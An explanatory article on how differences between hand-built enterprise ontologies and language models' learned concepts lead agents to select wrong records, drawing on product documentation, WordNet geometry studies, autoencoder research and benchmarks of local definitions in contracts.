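# Concept mismatch between hand-built ontologies and language models in agent systems

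## How an agent acts on an enterprise ontology, and how a difference in concepts becomes a wrong action

In computing, an ontology is an explicit, machine-readable model of some part of the world. It defines the kinds of things in it, the relations between them and the rules that apply to them. Companies now write ontologies of their own customers, orders and staff, and connect these ontologies to AI agents. An agent is a program built around a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text, which it uses to interpret requests and operate other software.

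A company whose agent acts on an ontology has two sources for the meaning of its own vocabulary: the ontology, which its staff wrote, and the language model, which learned how words like "customer" and "order" are used mostly from documents written outside the company. The two agree on many words, but where they differ, the agent can carry out a valid command on the wrong customers.

### What an ontology contains

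*A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) gives the usual definition of an ontology, "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualisation is a simplified picture, adopted for some purpose, of which objects exist in a field and how they relate. The specification turns that picture into a vocabulary of classes (kinds of things, such as Component), relations (such as "connects"), functions and individual objects. A thing that belongs to a class is an instance of it. Each term has a description for human readers and logical constraints, or axioms, for machines.

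In one of Gruber's examples, from an ontology of engineering parts, an axiom states that if one thing connects to another, then both are components and neither is a part of the other. A program can use this axiom to reject the statement that an engine connects to its own piston, but it cannot work out which components do connect, because the implication runs only one way. Ontolingua, the system that Gruber's paper describes, had a separate keyword for two-way definitions, which give necessary and sufficient conditions and so settle exactly what falls under a term. A one-way definition leaves much open, and the text for human readers has to supply the rest. Ontolingua did not parse that text but passed it along as documentation.

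For Gruber, a program "commits" to an ontology if its observable actions are logically consistent with the definitions, whatever its internal workings. He compared the definitions to type declarations in a software library, which a compiler can check mechanically. A footnote adds that the programmers are really the ones who commit to using the terms consistently and who "share the meanings". That was reasonable in 1993, when a person had written every line of code that handled the word "resource". Software can still check a language model agent's actions against the axioms, but nobody wrote the part of the model that handles the word "customer", so no programmer has committed to using it in the ontology's sense.

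### What enterprise products add

An enterprise ontology is a hand-written, machine-readable model of the kinds of things in one organisation, their relations, the organisation's rules and often its permitted actions. A category is a kind of thing that the ontology explicitly defines, such as Customer or Incident. MIT Sloan's *Why a semantic layer is pivotal to your AI strategy*, an August 2026 article about a briefing from the university's Center for Information Systems Research, gives the usual reason for wanting such a model. A company's systems label the same customers differently and apply different definitions to them, so an AI system that draws on several of these systems can produce plausible but wrong answers.

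Palantir, an American software company, builds its data platform Foundry around an ontology. Palantir's *Core concepts* explains the ontology's parts by comparing them to tables. An object type corresponds to a table, an object to a row, a property to a column, and a link type to a join between two tables. Palantir's *Types reference* gives the example of an object type Airport, with LHR (London Heathrow) as one object and name and country among its properties. These parts resemble Gruber's classes, instances and relations.

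The larger addition is the action type, which defines a set of changes that a user can make in a single transaction. Palantir's *Action types* gives the example of Assign Employee, where the user supplies the employee's new role as a parameter, in a standardised form. A rule can then link the employee to a new manager, a side effect can notify the old and new managers, and a validation can restrict the action to authorised staff, such as those in human resources. Someone in human resources can then make "Melissa Chang" a "Product Manager" in one step, without editing each property by hand. Palantir calls action types and functions the "kinetic elements" of the ontology, where functions are code that can read objects and compute over them.

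Microsoft's counterpart is Fabric IQ, part of its data platform Fabric. Microsoft uses the terms entity types and relationships for what Palantir calls object types and link types, and adds "bindings" that tie each definition to particular columns of real data. Microsoft says it wants every team to mean the same thing by a word such as "shipment". Its product overview extends this aim to software. One definition of Customer is meant to govern how reports, notebooks and agents interpret the data, and agents can then "recommend or trigger governed actions". Rules can also trigger actions without an agent. In one Microsoft example, a retailer has the entity types Store, Freezer, Product and SaleEvent, and a rule sends an email when a freezer stays too warm for too long. In spring 2026 chafia, a member of the product team, announced in *What's next for Fabric IQ Ontology* that agents from outside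 Microsoft would also be able to use the ontology, through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

Fabric IQ left preview in autumn 2026. On 28 August, Snodgrass (2026) wrote in *Fabric IQ*, a product roadmap from the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, that the product was still incomplete for production use and needed substantial data-governance work. By 30 September, the French trade publication LeMagIT was reporting its general availability. Serra (2026), in *Announcements from the Microsoft Fabric Community Conference*, notes that Microsoft's keynotes and documentation sometimes disagree on the release status of individual components.

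Customers welcomed the release, according to LeMagIT's *Ontologies et agents IA* (2026), but one, the electrical-equipment distributor Sonepar, warned that building the necessary ontologies remains an organisational problem. Gruber had already noted in 1993 that ontologies do not address how groups of people reach consensus on a common conceptualisation. Software can store a single definition of Customer and apply it everywhere, but the sales and finance departments still have to agree on that definition.

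### From a request to a changed record

Suppose a company's billing manager types to an agent, "Waive this month's service fee for all active customers." Six steps lead from that sentence to a changed record, and the model's learned concepts affect the first four. A learned concept is what a trained model treats as falling under a word, as its behaviour or internal activations show.

The model first has to work out from the request what the manager wants, for whom, and which fee is at issue. The agent's standing instructions may do little to explain the terms. Microsoft's sample code for connecting an agent to Fabric IQ lists "customers, orders, products, and pipelines" as things the agent can ask about, but defines none of them. The agent has to retrieve the definitions from the ontology.

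The agent then chooses a category. The company's ontology might contain Customer, Account, Contract and Contact, and the manager's phrase could plausibly refer to any of them. "Active" might correspond to its own category, to a property such as account status, or to a rule that combines several properties. Because the category names are ordinary English words, a model can match them to the request by what those words mean elsewhere, without using the ontology's definitions.

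The third step is to select records. The model, or a translation layer around it, turns the phrase into a query with explicit conditions. In Fabric IQ, the NL2Ontology component converts a natural-language question into a detailed query plan, executes it and returns the results. The learned concept influences only the conditions, since the database returns exactly the records that meet them. Some products limit that influence further. In Serra's example, a sales manager asks Microsoft's Copilot assistant to compare revenue by region, using an existing report. The answer relies on the report's existing definition of revenue, so the model has to find the right report but does not have to decide what revenue is.

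The model then fills in the action's parameters: the account, the fee, the month, and perhaps a reason code. A standardised form such as Palantir's Assign Employee can exclude a misspelt role, but it cannot detect when a correctly spelt role is the wrong one. In the billing case, the model has to decide whether "service fee" includes the surcharge for paper invoices. Unless the ontology defines the term, the model will rely on its general understanding of the phrase.

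The fifth step is the formal check, an automatic test of whether a query or action obeys the types and rules in the ontology. Is the target an Account? Is the amount a number in the permitted range? May this user waive fees at all? In Microsoft's instructions for connecting agents, all requests run as the signed-in user and respect that user's permissions, which is a test of access and has no bearing on meaning. By this stage the words "active customers" have disappeared. The check receives a list of account numbers, every one of them genuine. (Researchers have measured how much such checks catch in data-analysis agents.)

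Finally, the agent writes its changes to the ontology. In Foundry, this is a single transaction that can change many objects, and every application that uses the ontology then shows the new values. Notifications may reach customers before anyone has reviewed the list of accounts. A second agent that checks an account the next day will find a waived fee and nothing to indicate that the first agent interpreted a phrase too broadly.

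Microsoft argues in its overview that agents can move on to "safe, auditable actions" because the ontology includes business rules and constraints. "Auditable" seems fair, since a governed action can leave a record of who changed what. Whether the actions are safe depends on how much of the meaning of "active customer" someone has turned into a rule that the fifth step can test. Product documentation is good evidence of how a system is meant to work, but not of how often it goes wrong.

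### Comparing two sets of records

In logic, the extension of a term is the set of things it applies to. We can compare an ontology with a model by comparing the extensions they give a word, without looking inside the model. If O is the set of records that the ontology places under the word, and M is the set that the model would place under it, then a concept mismatch is a difference between O and M.

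The definition makes mismatch countable, but it has two limits. First, M is not fixed for a given model, because the model may select different records when the request is worded differently or the prompt includes more context. Second, two different definitions can pick out the same records for a while. In a company two months old, every open account may have made a payment within the last 90 days, so "open" and "paid in the last 90 days" pick out the same accounts, though they will no longer do so a year later.

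Suppose the invented company's ontology defines an active customer as an account that has made a payment in the last 90 days, and 6,200 accounts meet that definition. The model treats any account that is not closed as active, and selects 9,000. Of these, 6,000 meet the ontology's definition. The other 3,000 have paid nothing for more than 90 days, and they receive a waiver that the company did not intend. The agent also misses 200 accounts that paid within the period and have since closed, but still have a final bill to settle.

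Two standard measures describe the result. Precision is the share of the selected records that are right, and recall is the share of the right records that the agent selected:

precision = |O ∩ M| / |M| = 6,000 / 9,000 ≈ 67%

recall = |O ∩ M| / |O| = 6,000 / 6,200 ≈ 97%

Overall accuracy would hide the problem. If the company has 20,000 accounts, including closed ones, the agent treated 16,800 (84 per cent) correctly, but most of those are old closed accounts that nobody would have confused with active customers. Researchers who want a single number more often use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 79 per cent here.

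The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the model had taken "active" to mean "paid this week" and selected 1,500 accounts, all of them correct, precision would have been 100 per cent and recall 24 per cent. Which failure is worse depends on the action. Low precision is worse when an agent suspends accounts, because customers in good standing lose their service, while low recall is worse when it sends out a safety notice, because some customers who should receive the notice don't.

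Every write in the example passes the formal check because each target is an Account, the amount is within range, and the billing manager has authority to waive fees. The query that selected the 9,000 accounts is a silent semantic error, a query that runs without an error message but returns a result with the wrong business meaning. The 3,000 unintended waivers are misexecutions, actions that the system carries out but with the wrong target, content or effect for the organisation.

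A better check could have prevented some of these errors. If the waiver action had required the target account to meet the 90-day condition, the software would have refused the 3,000 wrong writes, and precision would have risen to 100 per cent. Recall would not have changed, because a check on an action examines only the writes that an agent submits, and the agent submitted none for the 200 accounts it overlooked. To find those accounts, someone has to compare the agent's selection with the full set that the ontology defines.

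### Kinds of mismatch

The active-customer case is a disagreement about where a category ends. There are other kinds of mismatch, and looking at how the two sets relate helps distinguish them. The examples in the table are invented, though two use names from the makers' own examples.

| Kind of mismatch | Relation between the ontology's set and the model's | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Different meaning | Little or no overlap | "Order" in the ontology is a purchase from a supplier; the model selects sales to customers |
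| Different boundary | Large overlap, with disagreement at the edges | "Active customer" as paid in the last 90 days, or as not closed |
| Different level of detail | One side separates what the other puts together | The ontology separates Prospect, Trial User and Customer; the model treats all three as customers |
| Confused identity | Same category, wrong individual | A company has two employees with the name Melissa Chang, and the agent promotes the wrong one |
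| Missing category | The ontology has no set for the word | A retailer's ontology has Freezer but nothing for refrigerated lorries, and the agent files a lorry's fault under Freezer |

A difference of meaning can be the easiest kind to notice, since a list of suppliers' invoices does not look like a list of sales. Boundary differences are harder to notice because most of the result is right. A manager who checks ten accounts from the list of 9,000 will find, on average, six or seven that belong there, and the other three or four will also be real customers with open accounts.

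Comparing whole categories does not reveal confused identity. The ontology and the model can classify exactly the same records as employees but match the name "Melissa Chang" to different ones. Finding this mismatch requires comparing the single record that each matches to the name.

### Three causes

The same wrong list of 9,000 accounts can have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. No model could be expected to guess the 90-day rule, because it is a local definition, a meaning that one document, company or community gives to a word and that may differ from ordinary usage.

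In the simplest case, the model never saw the rule, which might be in an analyst's handbook or in a description field of the ontology that the agent did not retrieve. Because the definition was missing, the model used the phrase's ordinary sense. The remedy is to give the model the definition when it needs it.

A different failure occurs when the model overrides a definition it was given. In this case, the 90-day rule was in the model's input, but the model filtered on account status anyway. Experiments with contracts and company glossaries test for this directly by giving familiar words unfamiliar meanings. More documentation may not help, since the model has already disregarded some. It may be better to take the decision away from the model. For instance, the ontology's own software could compute which customers belong to an Active Customer category, so that the model only has to name the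 category.

The third cause is an ontology that is wrong, outdated or missing a category it needs. Suppose that the invented company also sells annual plans. A subscriber who paid for a full year five months ago is in good standing but falls outside the 90-day rule. An agent that followed the ontology exactly would score 100 per cent on both precision and recall against it, but would still deny these subscribers a waiver that the company wanted them to have. The scores measure only agreement with the ontology. Judging whether the action was right requires knowing which records the organisation meant to include, and usually nobody has written that down.

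An ontology can also have correct definitions but outdated data. According to Microsoft's documentation during the preview of Fabric IQ, new rows in a source would not appear in the ontology until someone refreshed it manually. An agent could therefore treat a customer who had paid the day before as inactive.

An engineer can separate the first two causes by checking whether the definition was in the model's input and, if it wasn't, running the request again with it added. If the selection then falls from 9,000 to the correct 6,200, the missing definition was the cause. If the definition was already in the input, or the selection stays near 9,000 after it is added, the model is overriding it. A rerun won't expose a faulty ontology, because the agent's output and the ontology may agree completely. To find that kind of error, someone has to ask the people who use the term, in the billing department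 or elsewhere, whether annual subscribers count.

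## WordNet: do a model's internal categories match a hand-built hierarchy?

WordNet is a hand-built database of English that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. Its unit is the synset, a set of words that share one meaning, and the main relation between its nouns is "is a kind of". For example, an owl is a kind of bird, which is a kind of animal, which is a kind of organism. WordNet lacks the customer records, business rules and permitted actions of an enterprise ontology, but both arrange categories under broader ones. It also covers everyday words that appear many times in any language model's training data. Researchers therefore use it to test whether a model contains categories that someone could find and measure before an agent acts on them.

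WordNet is only one way to categorize the world, and its categories are sometimes odd. For example, its subcategories of "animal" include "chordate" and "invertebrate", where most people would expect "fish". A model's categories can therefore differ from WordNet's without being wrong.

### Categories as vectors

A language model's internal state at each step of processing text is a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, or vector, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space.

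Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to the last stage of a model, where it chooses the next token (a word or part of a word). Each token y in the vocabulary has a fixed vector γ(y), and the model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x). The better the two line up, the more probable the token:

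P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model has a vector for "animal", adding it to λ(x) should make animal words more likely and change nothing else. In a conference presentation, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) used the unfinished sentence "I have a" as an example. Adding the vector should make "tiger" and "dog" more likely relative to "flower" and "car", without making "dog" more likely relative to "tiger". So every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector, and every non-animal word must have a dot product of zero with it. Park and colleagues expected a real model to meet this condition only roughly.

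The same reasoning applies to subcategories. A push towards "animal" should not change the balance between mammals and birds, so the vector for "mammal" has to be the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular component. In two dimensions, animal might be (2, 0), mammal (2, 1) and bird (2, −1). The step from animal to mammal is then (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 0) because their dot product is zero.

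Park and colleagues define a category as the set of vocabulary words that fall under it. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" if every word in the mammal set is also in the animal set. This again compares extensions, which here contain words instead of customer records.

### How well WordNet fitted

The tests used Gemma-2B from Google and LLaMA-3-8B from Meta, both small open models. Park and colleagues kept the WordNet categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb synsets. For each synset, they estimated a vector from 70 per cent of its words and tested it on the other 30 per cent. On a scale where a member should score 1 and a non-member 0, the held-out words in the noun hierarchy scored close to 1 on average, and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words dropped to about 0. The results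 for LLaMA were much the same.

The right angles also appeared across the noun hierarchy. The cosine between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child was close to zero, meaning the two were nearly perpendicular. When a randomly chosen category replaced the true parent, the cosine was far from zero.

Park and colleagues then calculated how adding a vector would change the odds of the model's next word. The plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of a reptile word over a mammal word by only −0.06. But the standard deviation of the second change across word pairs was 1.22, so for a pair one standard deviation from the mean, the odds changed by a factor of more than three. The vector has little average effect on the odds between mammals and reptiles, but often shifts the odds between a particular mammal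 and a particular reptile. This matters for an agent that suspends accounts, because it acts on particular accounts. The calculation also covers only the odds of one next word, not whether a model can write a query that selects the right records.

### Nonsense categories with the same geometry

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the right angles are close to inevitable. Before measuring anything, Park and colleagues rescale the token vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In a space with many dimensions, this leaves almost all pairs of vectors nearly perpendicular.

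A toy case in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows the consequence. Take six tokens, a to f, whose vectors all have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. Declare that a, b and c are "bleggs", and that a is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". Let the blegg vector be the average of a, b and c, and the lant vector be a. Then:

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

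The made-up hierarchy has exactly the predicted geometry. (The original example adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which makes this product nonzero. Averaging matches the scaling that Park and colleagues use.) A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be exactly perpendicular. But in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically differs from zero by only about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

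Golechha and colleagues also ran Park's published code on categories that should have failed. Five groups of unrelated objects produced similar right angles, and so did random vectors that didn't come from a trained model. "Joy" and "sadness" were also perpendicular, although opposites should presumably point in opposite directions.

So right angles alone are weak evidence that a model has a category. Park's controls answer part of the objection. When the researchers drew a separate 70 per cent sample of words for each category, the real vectors stayed at right angles, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of around −0.2. The held-out words are even stronger evidence, because Gemma's vectors predicted which further words WordNet lists as mammals, which would be impossible if the category were just a list of unrelated objects.

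Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that this structure comes from how often words appear near each other in text. They repeated the parent-and-child test on Gemma 2B and found angles close to, but not exactly, 90 degrees. They then built artificial vectors, assuming only that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text, and got the same pattern. In their fitted formula, the association between two words falls by about 70 per cent with each additional step between them in the hierarchy.

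That assumption also predicts the order in which distinctions appear. In a small hierarchy of organisms, the first major split should separate plants from animals, and the next ones should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this order in Gemma and in word2vec, a much simpler method from 2013 that learns word vectors from neighbouring words. Ordinary statistics about which words occur together are therefore enough to produce Gemma's hierarchy, without a special mechanism for categories.

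The match with WordNet may not extend to company vocabulary. A model's "mammal" resembles WordNet's because much public text uses the word in roughly WordNet's way, but hardly any uses "active customer" to mean an account that has paid in the last 90 days. The experiments also avoid the kinds of terms that cause trouble in business. Nava and Wyart excluded words with more than one meaning among their candidates, which might well rule out "order" and "account", and Park's method assigns a vector to a single token, whereas "active customer" is a phrase. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that most geometric accounts treat concepts as static. An agent, however, always meets a word in a context, such as a billing request. The paper points to newer work on number concepts, which defines them by relations that stay stable across contexts.

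### Comparing models with people

Specialists built WordNet, and its categories may not be the ones ordinary people use. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with the results of classic 1970s psychology experiments. In those experiments, people judged how well items such as "chair" or "robin" represented categories such as furniture or birds. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

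Shani and colleagues first used an algorithm to sort each model's vectors for the items into as many groups as people had used. They scored the agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a match no better than chance and 1 for identical groupings. All the models beat chance, averaging about 0.45 for the vectors at their input and about 0.55 at each model's best internal layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2vec came close to the modern models, which fits Nava and Wyart's explanation.

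Shani and colleagues describe this as broad agreement on category boundaries. "Broad" seems fair, but the score doesn't show which items landed in the wrong group, so it cannot distinguish a model that misplaces a few borderline items in every category from one that merges two whole categories. People also treat category membership as a matter of degree. Some of the 1970s data come from an experiment by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which found that a dress counts as clothing more clearly than a plaster does. An ontology usually has to place such items either inside or outside a category.

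The second comparison concerned typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers tested whether a model's vector for "robin" is closer to its vector for "bird" than its vector for "penguin" is. They compared people's typicality rankings with the model's closeness rankings, using a correlation coefficient that is 1 when the order is identical. BERT reached 0.38, but most text-generating models, the kind used in agents, stayed below 0.15. The layers that separated categories best matched people's rankings less well than the input vectors did.

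This may not be a defect for an agent. In an ontology, an unusual customer is as much a Customer as a typical one, and Park's ideal vector likewise represents every animal as equally an animal. A model cannot meet that standard and also reproduce people's sense that some members are better examples than others. A low correlation also does not mean that a model would answer "no" if asked whether a penguin is a bird, since the test only compares vectors.

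The method requires access to a model's internals, so Shani and colleagues could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. A company that rents a closed model cannot inspect its vectors either, and must compare sets of records instead.

### Features that miss some of their members

Where the internals are open, a popular tool for reading them is the sparse autoencoder, an extra network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector a as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

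f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f lists how strongly each dictionary entry, or feature, is active, and â is the reconstruction of a. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. If a feature responded only to customers, an engineer might hope to read the model's Customer category directly from it.

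Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested such readings on words that begin with a given letter, a category with no disputed members. They encountered feature splitting, a known complication in which a single concept is spread over several features. In one autoencoder for the model Gemma-2-2B, the letter L had one feature for capitals and another for lower case. This does little harm, because anyone who finds both features can combine them.

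Absorption is harder to spot. Another autoencoder had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". Instead, a separate feature for "short" activated, which contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, the feature no longer affected how the model spelled the word. The model did represent the fact that "short" begins with S, but the autoencoder had stored it in the feature for "short".

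This happens because training penalises the autoencoder for each active feature. Every occurrence of "short" is also a word that starts with S, so the autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two by including the general category in the specific feature. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which a general feature was present 25 per cent of the time and a specific one 5 per cent, always together with the general one. The autoencoder's "general" feature learned to respond only when the specific one was absent, so it had perfect precision but missed a fifth of the cases it should have detected. The same thing happened to some degree in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing the autoencoder's size or the strength of the penalty did not remove it.

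Absorption arises wherever one category contains another, and an ontology consists largely of such pairs. Suppose a model has one feature for customers and another for charities that are customers. The general feature might then stay inactive for charities, even if the model treats them as customers in every respect. An engineer who checked that feature's strongest examples would find only customers, none of them charities, and would wrongly conclude that the model leaves charities out. Chanin and colleagues tested spelling, not business categories, but their proof depends only on one category containing another. In their tests, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples identified first letters better than any of the autoencoders. But a company would need labelled examples of customers to train a classifier for Customer, so it would be testing for a category it had already defined.

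### Inheritance with exceptions

A model can have a suitable category and still misapply the rules attached to it. Business rules often apply to every category below them in a hierarchy unless an exception overrides them. For example, customers pay a service fee, charities are customers but do not pay it, and hospital charities do pay it even though they are charities. In *DERELAB* (August 2026), Sadhu, Shahad and Marino tested this kind of reasoning with invented words such as "Kitylu" and "Deraw", so that no model could rely on prior knowledge of them.

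Each conversation describes a small hierarchy, gives a property of its top category, and asks whether a category at the bottom has that property. It then adds facts one at a time and repeats the question after each. A new fact may block the property partway down, restore it at a more specific level, or concern a different branch and change nothing. The possible answers are yes, no and unknown, and an algorithm computes the correct one at every step. The hierarchies are either single chains or branching trees.

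| Model | Chain, easy | Chain, hard | Tree, easy | Tree, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.0% | 70.5% | 96.6% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.2% | 74.6% | 95.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, without extended reasoning | 90.7% | 62.5% | 91.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.8% | 53.9% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 43.8% | 60.2% | 39.7% |

On the hard trees, both Llama models did little better than the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. The conversation contained every fact they needed, and the invented words had no usual meaning to fall back on, so the errors came from applying the hierarchy itself. A familiar word with a different local meaning could cause further errors.

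The models sometimes applied a fact about one branch to another. In the easy trees, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer after 36 per cent of the facts that should have changed nothing, such as a fact about a sibling category. GPT-5.1 did so after about 1 per cent. In the fee example, this mistake would be like exempting hospital charities because of a new rule about schools.

After answering yes, GPT-5.1 was 25 percentage points less accurate when given a fact that overturned that answer than when given one that supported it. For Qwen3-32B the gap was 30 points, but it shrank to 7 when Sadhu and colleagues turned on extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem before answering. Extended reasoning also raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on irrelevant facts in the hard trees from 68 to 94 per cent.

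## Contracts and company glossaries: familiar words with local meanings

Contracts and company glossaries often give a familiar word a special meaning. A distribution agreement may define "Trademarks" as a short list of names in an appendix, then use the word throughout later clauses without repeating the list. This works for a reader who has seen the definition, but a language model that receives only one of the later clauses will probably take the word in its ordinary sense.

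In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) measured how often language models answer wrongly because they lack a local definition. They asked the models each multiple-choice question with and without the definition, as in the rerun suggested for the billing request.

The questions come from four sources. For the first set, the researchers invented the vocabulary of a trading desk and a restaurant group, so they could decide in advance which words would have unusual meanings. The second uses CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts. The third uses the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities. Gamers, for instance, use "tank" for a player whose job is to absorb attacks aimed at teammates. The fourth uses the documentation of a decentralised exchange, a system for trading cryptocurrencies without a central operator. Wu and Xiao treat the Reddit and exchange sets as exploratory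 because their sources often allow more than one answer.

### The Trademarks question

In one CUAD contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to notify the manufacturer of any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. If a third party starts using a confusingly similar name that is not in Exhibit A, must the distributor report it?

Under the contract's definition, the answer is no. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra answered correctly only when given the definition. The two concepts differ in their boundaries, because the contract's set is a closed list and the model's set also includes names that resemble those on the list. Acting on the wrong answer, an agent authorized to send notices would have sent one that the contract did not call for, and a formal check would not have flagged it.

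The reporting clause gives no sign that "Trademarks" has a narrow meaning. This matters because many systems search a contract for passages that seem relevant to the question and give the model only those. A definitions clause may share few words with a question about reporting duties, so the search can easily miss it. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval experiments on the contracts, the retrieved passages included the definition the model needed only 29 to 44 per cent of the time.

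### Familiar words cause more errors than unknown ones

The invented vocabulary contains three classes of words: common words with new meanings, made-up words, and words in their usual meaning. The error rates without definitions were:

| Class of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word in its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

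DeepSeek V4 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6-astra both made the most errors on redefined common words, even though the made-up words were rarer. The usual meaning of a common word often fits the passage well enough to mislead the model, whereas a made-up word has no usual meaning, so the model has to work out its meaning from the surrounding text.

Asking the model again does not help much. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 of these questions with its randomness turned off and got 229 wrong. Wu and Xiao then drew ten more answers to each question with the randomness on. For 93 of the 229 errors, all ten answers repeated the same mistake. A majority vote among the ten was still wrong on 142 of the 229 (62 per cent), and on 65 per cent of the errors that involved redefined common words.

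Even the count of 87 errors that the vote corrected may overstate the benefit of voting. In 61 of them, all ten answers were right. If the first answer was the model's most probable one, ten draws should all agree on a different answer less than once in a thousand questions. The two runs probably differed in something besides randomness, and in those 61 cases a single new answer would have done as well as a vote.

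A second model is not an independent check either. DeepSeek V4 Flash was also wrong on 78 per cent of the cases that GPT-6-astra got wrong. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the expected figure would be 29 per cent. When a company has one model review another's work, both may therefore misread the same term.

### Confidence as a warning signal

If models were less confident when they lacked a definition, an agent could look terms up only when it was unsure. Wu and Xiao tested this using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 means every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

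On redefined common words, disagreement among DeepSeek V4 Flash's ten answers scored 0.557. The model's stated confidence scored 0.463, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. On made-up words, its stated confidence scored 0.715.

Confidence was a weaker signal without a definition, which is when the agent most needed to know that something was missing. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, reports a confidence score with each answer. On contract questions, this signal scored 0.636 without a definition and 0.868 with a short explanation drafted from the contract. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the rise may not mean that Jev became better at judging its own answers.

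An unfamiliar abbreviation is easier to notice than a familiar word with a local meaning. Raghavan, Nychis and Murty (2026), in *X-SYNTH*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a log of a salesperson's on-screen activity and asked it to identify business opportunities the salesperson should record. One event was an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO" and a contract attached. The model followed the account history and the email thread but listed both abbreviations as unknown. It suggested that FZ might be a document type, a system or a process step, and that PO might mean "purchase order" or "project owner". It then concluded that there was nothing to file.

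At this company, FZ stands for "Formal Zone", the sales platform's term for a new opportunity record, so the email was an explicit request to file one. X-SYNTH, a system that selects relevant context from workers' past activity, inferred the meaning from 47 of the salesperson's earlier interactions and recommended filing the opportunity.

So the model can identify a missing definition and still get the task wrong. Here it left something out rather than carrying it out incorrectly, and the task was to propose opportunities, not to ask about vocabulary. The two kinds of failure would leave different evidence. An engineer searching the model's reasoning for terms it marked as unknown would find FZ, but might not find a familiar word like "Trademarks".

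The X-SYNTH example is a single trace chosen by Raghavan and two colleagues, who all work for the product's vendor, Workfabric AI. In their wider test, Claude Opus 4.6 found 20 of 210 real opportunities by itself and 130 with X-SYNTH. They attribute much of the difference to company vocabulary, but X-SYNTH also selects evidence from several days of activity, and the test does not separate the two effects.

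### What repairs the errors

Wu and Xiao compared three kinds of explanation: the source's original definition, a summary a model drafted from that source, and an explanation the answering model wrote from its general knowledge. For the third kind, the model knew the field but did not see the source. The table shows accuracy for DeepSeek's V4 Flash on the invented vocabulary and for its successor, V4.1 Flash, on the other two sets.

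| Text added to the question | Invented vocabulary | Reddit glossaries | Exchange documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 65.7% | 67.2% |
| Original definition | 96.6% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Summary drafted from the source | 94.9% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Model's own explanation | 70.8% | 61.6% | 74.0% |

On the invented vocabulary, the original definition corrected 209 wrong answers and made 6 right answers wrong. The model's own explanation corrected 86 and made 79 wrong, and on the Reddit questions it did more harm than good. The model's general knowledge produced the wrong reading, so writing that knowledge down adds little. If a company has a model write its ontology's descriptions from the category names alone, it will probably have the same problem.

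Some of the improvement could come from matching words. For the invented vocabulary, choosing the option that shared the most words with the drafted summary gave the right answer 69 per cent of the time. Wu and Xiao looked separately at 180 questions where none of the three explanations gave this clue. The original definition still raised accuracy from 61.7 to 91.1 per cent, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54.4 per cent. On the Reddit and exchange sets, the question writers had seen the original entries, so their questions may have favoured the original wording over the summaries.

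Real contracts were harder. On 1,500 contract questions, definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy only from 78.7 to 84.0 per cent. They corrected 163 of its 320 errors, about half, but also turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Wu and Xiao drew equal numbers of questions from five bands of difficulty, which made the sample harder than average. After adjusting for this, they estimate that without definitions the model would get 13.2 per cent of all 6,529 contract questions wrong.

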